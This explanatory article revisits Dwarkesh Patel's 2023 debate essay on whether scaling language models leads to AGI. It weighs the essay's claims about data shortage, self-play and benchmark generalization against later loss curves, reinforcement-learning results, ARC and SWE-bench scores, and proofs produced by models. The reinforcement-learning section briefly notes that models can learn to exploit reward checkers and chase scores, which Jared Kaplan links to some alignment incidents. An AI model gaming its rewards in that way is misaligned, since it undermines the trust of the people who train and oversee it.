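# Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 essay "Will scaling work?" and how its arguments have fared

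## What did the 2023 essay argue?

*Will scaling work?*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 26 December 2023, is about whether language models will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) if developers keep making them larger and training them on more data. Patel wrote most of it as a debate between two invented characters, the Believer and the Skeptic, and gave his own view at the end. By AGI he meant AI that could automate most cognitive labour and speed up further AI research. He expected such systems by 2040 or much sooner if scaling worked, and thought they would take far longer if it failed.

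OpenAI's GPT-4 had been public for less than a year at the time. Anthropic offered Claude 2, and Google had just announced Gemini Ultra.

### Scaling, pretraining and loss

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run a huge amount of text through the network and adjust the parameters to make it better at predicting the next token, a piece of text that averages about 0.8 of an English word. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. Scaling means increasing parameters, data and computation together. Researchers count computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

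The case for scaling rests on how regularly loss falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. E, the irreducible loss, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text itself is partly unpredictable.

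Hoffmann and colleagues found that to make the best use of a given computation budget, developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size and used the same computation. That ratio became the standard rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often go far above it on purpose, to get a small model that is cheap to run.

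### The data shortfall

The Skeptic speaks first and predicts that high-quality text will run out "next year", meaning 2024. Training an AI good enough to write a scientific paper would take about 1e35 FLOP, the Skeptic says, and would require five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) more data than seems to exist. The Skeptic worries that people hear "five orders" as "five times" and imagine that a couple of clever tricks will close the gap. Better algorithms, images and video, and repeated passes over the same text would each give a one-time gain, while the demand for data keeps growing exponentially.

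Patel does not show his calculation, but the usual approximations reproduce it. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so computation is 0.3 × D². Setting that equal to 1e35 gives about 6e17 tokens and 3e16 parameters. If the available data is five orders of magnitude short of 6e17 tokens, the usable stock is about 6 trillion tokens.

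Six trillion tokens is a small number for all the good text in the world, so the Skeptic's "data we have" is probably the amount a leading model of the day consumed. The same formula gives six trillion tokens for a run of 1e25 FLOP, which is about the size of the largest run in 2023 according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Going from 1e25 to 1e35 is ten orders of magnitude, and a footnote by Patel splits additional computation evenly between data and parameters, five orders each. The figure is also consistent with *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), which put the largest training sets of the time at around 10 trillion tokens.

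The shortfall is sensitive to its inputs. Data needs grow with the square root of computation, so if the 1e35 FLOP estimate is 100 times too high, the data gap shrinks by a factor of 10. The shortfall also depends on the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which holds at every scale only if α and β are equal, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. With Epoch AI's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the requirement at 1e35 FLOP is roughly ten times the 6e17 tokens that the fixed ratio gives.

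### Where the 1e35 figure comes from

In a footnote, Patel describes 1e35 FLOP as the computation needed to scale up a current model until nobody could tell its writing from a human's over the length of a scientific manuscript. This matches a chart in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), and Patel thanks both researchers at the end of the essay. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, uses a model's loss to judge its ability.

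The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor E measures how far its text departs statistically from human text. The smaller this excess, the more text a judge must read to tell with confidence whether the model or a human wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the idea with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, because hardly any game lasts that long. They argue likewise that if a judge could read a whole paper without detecting that a machine wrote it, the machine can do what a human author does.

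Human judges miss clues that an ideal judge would catch, so the method multiplies the required length by a guessed "slowdown" factor. With Epoch AI's constants, a model trained with 1e35 FLOP would have a loss about 0.004 above the floor. An ideal judge would need a few hundred tokens to reach 90% confidence. A human judge ten to fifty times slower would need between 4,000 and 22,000 tokens, and Epoch AI takes the average paper to be about 5,600 tokens long. So 1e35 is a reasonable reading of the chart, though Barnett and Besiroglu don't present it as a main result.

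Epoch AI also presents the method as a way to find an upper bound. Imitating human text perfectly is one way to do science, and other ways may need much less compute. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft-upper bound", probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, and states it in terms of 2023 algorithms. The Skeptic treats this bound as a requirement by saying "we'll need 1e35 FLOPs". The bound is also very rough. When Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, changed the guesses about judges and manuscript length within plausible limits, the forecast date for transformative AI moved by decades.

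Epoch AI put the same estimate into its own forecasting model and got a median date of 2029 for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution. The model has terms for spending, hardware and algorithms but not for the supply of text, which the Skeptic thinks is decisive.

### Self-play as the way out

If human text runs short, models might generate their own training material. Patel uses "self-play" loosely for any loop in which a model trains on its own judged attempts. The Skeptic sees two obstacles. First, new reasoning is hard to judge. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, could improve by playing itself because a game of Go has a winner, but nothing so clear shows whether a new piece of reasoning is right, and language models had so far been poor at correcting their own. Second, searching through possible lines of thought would take far more computation than searching through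 Go moves, in addition to the nine orders of magnitude that the Skeptic already counts between the biggest existing models and 1e35 FLOP.

The Believer first argues that if data is the only objection, then a program a few hundred lines long would have produced a human-level mind on a bigger internet, and people should be more astonished by that. GPT-4 came out of a crude process, since much of its training text was junk and predicting the next token has little to do with the jobs people want done. Because crude methods had gone so far, the Believer expects synthetic data to work too.

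This optimism rests on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and so teaches it nothing if every attempt fails. Once a model completes a long proof or a 500-line code change one time in a hundred, trainers can reward that success. When the rate has climbed to ten in a hundred and then ninety, they move on to 1,000-line changes. The model can judge imperfectly as long as it is better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, and the Believer thinks GPT-4 already was. Amodei had told Patel on the podcast that data would probably not be a blocker, without giving details.

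The Skeptic replies that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody had shown it could add new ones. The Skeptic argues that a new architecture would not solve the problem either, because it would have to improve data efficiency by more than the field had managed in the more than twenty years between the LSTM networks of the 1990s and today's transformers. The Skeptic discounts the confidence of people inside the labs because they are financially and emotionally invested. The Skeptic also suspects that needing so much data is a sign of a deeper problem. A model that reasons poorly after the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading may still reason poorly after two billion years' worth, an increase by the same factor of 100,000.

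The Believer replies in a footnote that people seem to learn from little data because evolution had already done hundreds of millions of years of training and stored a compressed result in the genome.

### Has scaling worked so far?

The Believer points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of computation, and that OpenAI had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The Believer therefore sees no reason to expect the next eight orders of magnitude to differ.

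The Skeptic answers that nobody wants next-token prediction for its own sake, and that models already beat people at it. The Believer then points to rising scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many school and professional subjects. The Skeptic objects that such tests reward memory, citing randomly picked questions that include one asking who was president when Bill Clinton was born. Progress seemed to have stalled even on these tests, since Gemini Ultra reportedly used almost five times as much computation as GPT-4 for nearly the same scores.

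Models did very poorly on tests that require sustained work or unfamiliar abstraction. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve real issues in software projects, GPT-4 resolved 1.7% of them and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. The Skeptic says models also did poorly on ARC's visual puzzles. A model could even name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The Skeptic therefore considers it premature to ask whether scaling will *continue* to work.

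The Believer blames the Gemini result on Google's weaker algorithms and asks why a hard limit would fall between mediocre and advanced reasoning, when models had already passed the limits that critics named in advance. GPT-4 was about a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3. Scaling up by another factor of 10,000 would still cost less than 1% of world GDP, and Britain invested 7% of its GDP in railways in 1847. The Believer thinks better algorithms and chips could make that 1% buy the equivalent of a 100-million-fold scale-up, a "GPT-8" whose copies would then do AI research.

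A hundred million is eight orders of magnitude, so the two characters are discussing nearly the same amount of scaling. The Believer has estimated the money and computation it would take, while the Skeptic is asking whether there is enough text to train on.

### Do models understand the world?

The Believer argues that to predict text well, a model must learn the process that produced it. To continue a passage of *The Selfish Gene*, for example, a model must understand evolution. Training on code also improves reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that the model has learned some structure common to both. When researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, they could reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal activations.

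The Skeptic grants that training compresses the world's regularities into a model but denies that this makes the model intelligent. In the Skeptic's view, Einstein was intelligent because he could discover relativity, and someone who is merely taught the theory doesn't become more intelligent. With a language model, the Skeptic argues, the training algorithm discovers the regularities. The Believer more or less declines to settle the question, replying that steam engines ran for a century before anyone fully understood thermodynamics and that the trend line matters more than the theory.

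An appendix covers two topics that Patel admits he doesn't understand well. The first is insight. A child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model has to be trained on the idea many times in many contexts. The Believer hopes that larger models will learn more efficiently, and cites "grokking", in which a network learns the general rule long after it has memorised its examples. The second topic is brains. Humans have about as many neurons as you would expect in a primate brain scaled up to human size, so evolution may also have found a design that scales.

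### Patel's own verdict

Patel leans towards the Believer. Recent progress made more sense to people who had expected scaling to work, and he thinks a model that reached the irreducible loss could automate most cognitive labour. But he accepts the Skeptic's central condition that models will never get near that loss without self-play or synthetic data. His "tentative probabilities" are 70% that scaling, algorithmic progress and better hardware together lead to AGI by 2040, and 30% that the Skeptic is right and language models, along with anything roughly like them, are a dead end. These add up to 100%, so they give no probability to scaling succeeding after 2040. Patel also assumes that whatever the labs are keeping secret would bring his dates forward.

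Later events can test several claims from the debate:

- High-quality text runs out in 2024, and the shortage holds models back.
- Models can learn from their own attempts even where there is no clear win condition.
- Reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that pretraining has already put there.
- Loss keeps falling predictably as computation grows by further orders of magnitude.
- Models that do well on MMLU stay weak on SWE-bench and ARC.
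- AGI arrives by 2040 through scaling, better algorithms and better hardware.

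## Did the data run out, and did self-play make up for it?

Human text did not run out in 2024, although the Skeptic had predicted it would. In a revised estimate that year, Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Training sets reported in 2025 were much smaller, at more than 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. Alibaba's total included synthetic textbooks, questions and answers, and code written by older Qwen models.

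The leading American labs don't publish their token counts, and they may be closer to the limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) describe large models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, and say developers train up to 100 times past the Chinchilla ratio so that the finished model is cheap to run. Going from 20 tokens per parameter to 2,000 raises the data needed for a 1e26 FLOP run from about 18 trillion tokens to about 180 trillion. So the Skeptic was wrong about the year data would run out, but less wrong about the pressure on supply. The "five orders of magnitude" shortfall is also smaller when measured against the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. A 1e35 FLOP run would need 6e17 tokens, about 2,000 times that stock, or a little over three orders of magnitude more.

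Computation has grown much less than either speaker imagined. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP each. 1e26 is nine orders of magnitude below 1e35.

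### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released the figures, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to compare models by their loss.

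Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average, over all tokens in the sample, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric average). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732, or 48%.

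Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in model size and data reduces loss by less than the one before, so steady scaling alone would not explain such a speed-up.

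gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a fairly mundane explanation. By most accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before a model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and used computing capacity that was already in place. gw estimates that there were five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which would leave time for a couple of overlapping scale-ups. gw presents this explanation as the null hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to know that it is what happened.

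Anthropic's own figures make gw's account more plausible. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. Loss therefore fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026. The later rate is about 2.4 times the earlier one, well short of sevenfold. Anthropic measures loss on different data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. But if some industry-wide change, such as AI doing the research, were the whole explanation, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent more sharply too.

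There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, and a tokenizer change from 2024 can't easily explain so large a fall within 2026. A more serious gap in the Believer's case is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which is needed to test whether loss still falls predictably as computation grows.

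The shortage of text was not a hard limit. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, which is the stall the Skeptic expected. But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, reached a loss of 0.876 during that stall, and the loss of OpenAI's models then fell steeply in a year when the internet had hardly grown. Synthetic data may have helped overcome the shortage, though, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of it went into these models.

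### Better data, at small scale

The Skeptic allowed for one-time gains from better use of the same text but didn't estimate their size. Patel and Jerry Han measured these gains in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public dataset, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP. They couldn't compare loss because the training data differed between models, so they scored the results on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

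At 1e19 FLOP, six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times more computation, and six years of better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, since a model that added them accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, they equal about 44 times more computation. That is a lot for something the Skeptic dismissed as a slight improvement, but it is still less than two orders of magnitude in computation and less than one in the amount of text.

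Patel and Han are cautious about extending their results to larger models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training data matters a great deal, whereas a large one may do better on a larger, less clean dataset than on many passes over a smaller, clean one. They also think new recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which a test at 1e19 FLOP can't measure.

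The experiment is also weak evidence about scarcity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 1e19 FLOP run needs about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion. So the gain came mostly from quality, and a fixed set of text can be filtered only so much. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can enlarge a dataset without harming the model. They say that if it can't, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no active reason to expect this.

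### How a model learns from its own attempts

Developers meanwhile found a way to train models on their own output without enlarging the pretraining set. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trainers start with a pretrained model and a collection of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, showing its full working. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and scores the attempt 1 or 0. The trainers then adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. They repeat the process with the updated model.

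The Believer's example of a model that succeeds one time in a hundred shows why the starting ability matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 64 attempts give a 47% chance of at least one success, and 500 give 99%. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, even 1,000 attempts give only a 0.1% chance, so the trainers will nearly always have nothing to reward.

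The Chinese company DeepSeek used a training method that turns a rare success into a strong signal. It gives each attempt a weight equal to its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. If one of 64 attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

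OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first prominent product of this approach. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. OpenAI kept its method secret, but *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, described DeepSeek's. DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first having it imitate human-written solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This is close to the climb from occasional to regular success that the Believer had described.

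DeepSeek's R1 also weakened the Skeptic's objection about computation. The Skeptic had assumed that a model would have to search a tree of possible thoughts, as AlphaGo searched moves. DeepSeek tried tree search and abandoned it. Instead, the model wrote each attempt from beginning to end. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for the base model.

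The Skeptic did better on the question of judging answers. The method took off for mathematics problems with known answers and programs with tests, which have something like AlphaGo's win condition. Nobody has an equivalent check for a business plan or a new theory in history. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning because the model being trained might learn to exploit it. Programs that check answers can be exploited too. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trains with thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, warns that a flaw in the reward for one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to such flawed tasks.

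### New ability, or better use of the old?

The Skeptic also claimed that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has put there. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the correct solutions that the trained models wrote.

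A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Training makes it more reliable but narrower, so that it solves the first problem 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

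Later experiments found exceptions. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, with measures to keep its answers varied. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had, and the gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun and colleagues (2025) used invented families of programming problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. Training with pass-or-fail rewards alone failed, for the reason the formula above gives. When the researchers first gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, the model solved almost nothing for a long time, then abruptly began solving almost all of the problems.

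These results count against the absolute form of the Skeptic's claim. Yue and colleagues' finding still looks right for what they studied, which was fairly short training on familiar kinds of problems. Part of the disagreement is also about what "latent" means. A language model assigns some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so with unlimited attempts any ability would count as latent. But if a base model's chance of success is one in a million, it needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, which for anyone who wants to use the model is much the same as not having the ability.

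### GPT-4o and o3

The best evidence for the size of the effect in commercial models is a comparison in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It combines OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
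| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from Anthropic, even for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's public index puts o3 at 147, so Anthropic's internal figure is at least roughly right. The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining, gained 10 points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. By 机器之心's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

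Reinforcement learning may not account for all 22 points, because heavier reinforcement learning, long written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, as Epoch AI points out. Training taught o3 to use a long chain of reasoning, but the model also needs time to write one. The comparison doesn't settle the argument about latent ability either, since a model that had only become more reliable would also score higher. It does show that capability can rise a long way without any change in pretraining loss, which neither speaker in the 2023 essay had allowed for.

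One of Epoch AI's tests suggests that the gains were uneven. Capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model has five tries to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had not been training models for such conditions.

### How far can reinforcement learning scale?

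In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argued that this source of progress would soon become very expensive. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimated that reinforcement learning must be scaled up by about twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time for the same gain. Earlier research had found that 1,000 times more thinking time is worth roughly 100 times more pretraining. Together, these estimates imply that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next, would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning.

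Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time, yet the attempt may run to thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. Labs could afford the first millionfold increase in this kind of training because they started from almost nothing, but Ord estimated that a second would multiply the total cost of training by about a thousand.

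The slowdown this implies had not appeared by the end of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, while its pretraining loss barely moved. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later than OpenAI.

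This does not refute Ord, because more thinking time, better training tasks and better algorithms could all have hidden a poor return on computation. Pretraining was also improving again from early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the capability indexes to match the break in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output, so benchmark scores can climb without better pretraining and need not jump when pretraining improves. Outside observers would see much the same pattern if reinforcement learning were contributing less and better pretraining were making up for it.

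### The way around 1e35 FLOP

Nearly nine months before o1, the Believer described the method that worked, which was to reward a model's occasional successes. The Believer expected models to improve because they criticise reasoning better than they produce it, but the early breakthroughs relied instead on answer keys and software tests to identify successes. The Believer also expected progress to come with enormous increases in spending on each model, and would not have guessed that Anthropic could reach the frontier in 2026 with training runs below 1e26 FLOP.

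The Skeptic was right that progress would depend on some form of self-play and that judging would be the hard part, but wrongly assumed that because reasoning in general has no win condition, large and useful parts of it have none either. Mathematics and programming do have win conditions, and training on them was enough to produce models that prove new theorems and write much of the software used in AI research.

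Nobody has tested the 1e35 figure, because no developer has tried to match a human scientific paper through pretraining alone. Barnett and Besiroglu's figure was a soft upper bound, so it allowed for a method that needed less compute. Developers found one, and they did not need the hundreds of quadrillions of tokens that the Skeptic asked for.

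## Do the benchmark gains show real generalization?

The Skeptic thought that MMLU, BIG-bench (a large collection of language tasks) and HumanEval (short programming exercises) test memory, or at most interpolation between examples the model has already seen, while SWE-bench and ARC test real problem-solving. The Skeptic argued that high scores on tests like MMLU proved little, because even the keenest believers in scaling admitted that the models were much less intelligent than people. Models now also score highly on SWE-bench and ARC, which by the Skeptic's reasoning should be much stronger evidence of intelligence.

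### SWE-bench and ARC

To resolve a SWE-bench issue, a model must change a software project's code so that the project's tests pass. In 2023, GPT-4 resolved 1.7% of the issues and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. Researchers showed each model the files that the human fix had changed, and the model had to write its whole change in one attempt, without running any code.

By August 2025 GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. This benchmark is a subset of 500 issues that programmers had screened for unclear wording and unfair tests, and GPT-5 could search the project, run code and try again. So the rise in scores reflects cleaner problems and better tools as well as a better model. The rise was also slower than the scenario *AI 2027* had forecast. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the scenario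 had put the score at 85% by the end of that month.

Models may have memorised SWE-bench solutions, because the issues and their accepted fixes are public. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes and that many of the issues models still failed had faulty tests. The Skeptic had offered SWE-bench as the alternative to tests of memory, but a high score on it is now fairly weak evidence against memorisation.

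Gains on ARC are harder to explain that way. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, keeps its scoring puzzles private. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small game-like environments without instructions.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
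|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: 5% (2024) | Early version of o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models: under 1% (March 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3%; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2: 79% (November 2026) |

ARC scores also depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on ARC's public practice puzzles, and the 87.5% run used about 170 times as much computation as a run that scored 75.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than with the standard setup.

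The Skeptic could point out that models started near zero on each new version of ARC-AGI, even after doing well on the one before. This suggests their skill was narrower than the scores implied, and developers may well have trained on similar puzzles afterwards. But a model that has practiced the format still has to work out the rule of a puzzle it has never seen. Progress also got faster with each version. Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and about a year and a half on ARC-AGI-2, then went from under 1% to 79% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months.

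### Tom Cruise's mother, and checking one's own work

The Skeptic's two other pieces of evidence have held up differently. One is the "reversal curse", which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named in 2023. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This happens because, in pretraining, a sentence that begins with Tom Cruise and ends with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, trains the model to produce her name after his, but does very little to train it to produce his name after hers. Models have no trouble reversing the same sentence when it is in the prompt, so the curse is a fault in how they store and retrieve facts, and poor evidence that they can't follow the logic.

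Researchers at Meta reduced the effect in 2024 by also training models on reversed text. The Tom Cruise question is now useless as a test because so many people have written about it online. The Believer's reply in Patel's essay looks about right in hindsight. The Believer argued that chimpanzees must have far more embarrassing gaps in their thinking, and that these gaps didn't show that primate brains had reached a limit.

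The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning was fair in 2023. That year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% when they asked it to review its answers without outside help. Reasoning models changed this. DeepSeek reported that, during reinforcement learning, its model began to recheck its working and switch approach when something looked wrong, without having been given examples of this. It is much less clear how well models judge their own work outside mathematics and programming.

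### Proofs that nobody had published

Solving open mathematical problems is the best evidence against memorisation, because there is no published answer to recall. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be than classical ones on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, says human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

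On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has verified the main result in all three cases.

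The Skeptic included "interpolation" among the lesser abilities, and the models may have only combined known techniques. But much of human mathematics is done the same way, and if models can use interpolation to settle questions that specialists had failed to settle for years, we no longer learn much about its limits by calling it interpolation.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects, more convincingly, that proving things is only part of mathematics. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve an answer and invent the concepts needed to ask them. People supplied the questions in the three examples above. The Skeptic's own example of intelligence was Einstein discovering relativity, which is closer to inventing a theory than to proving somebody else's conjecture. So the proofs refute the claim that models only remember, but leave open whether models can choose good questions or invent new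 concepts and theories.

Results that have not been fully checked by computer also warrant caution. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics from an internal model on 6 October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

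### Success on real tasks

The evidence is better for the Skeptic on most jobs, which have vaguer criteria for success than mathematical proofs and software tests do. The Skeptic had complained that benchmarks didn't measure whether a model could do a job over a month.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the usual measure for comparing models on long tasks. METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and then had models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the length it completes on 80% of them. tdo reports METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

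OpenAI and Google have since published data on the work their own staff hand to AI agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons estimated from benchmarks. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on benchmarks, but only about 12 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimate was therefore 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. When Naam matched each company's data to the models it was using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion.

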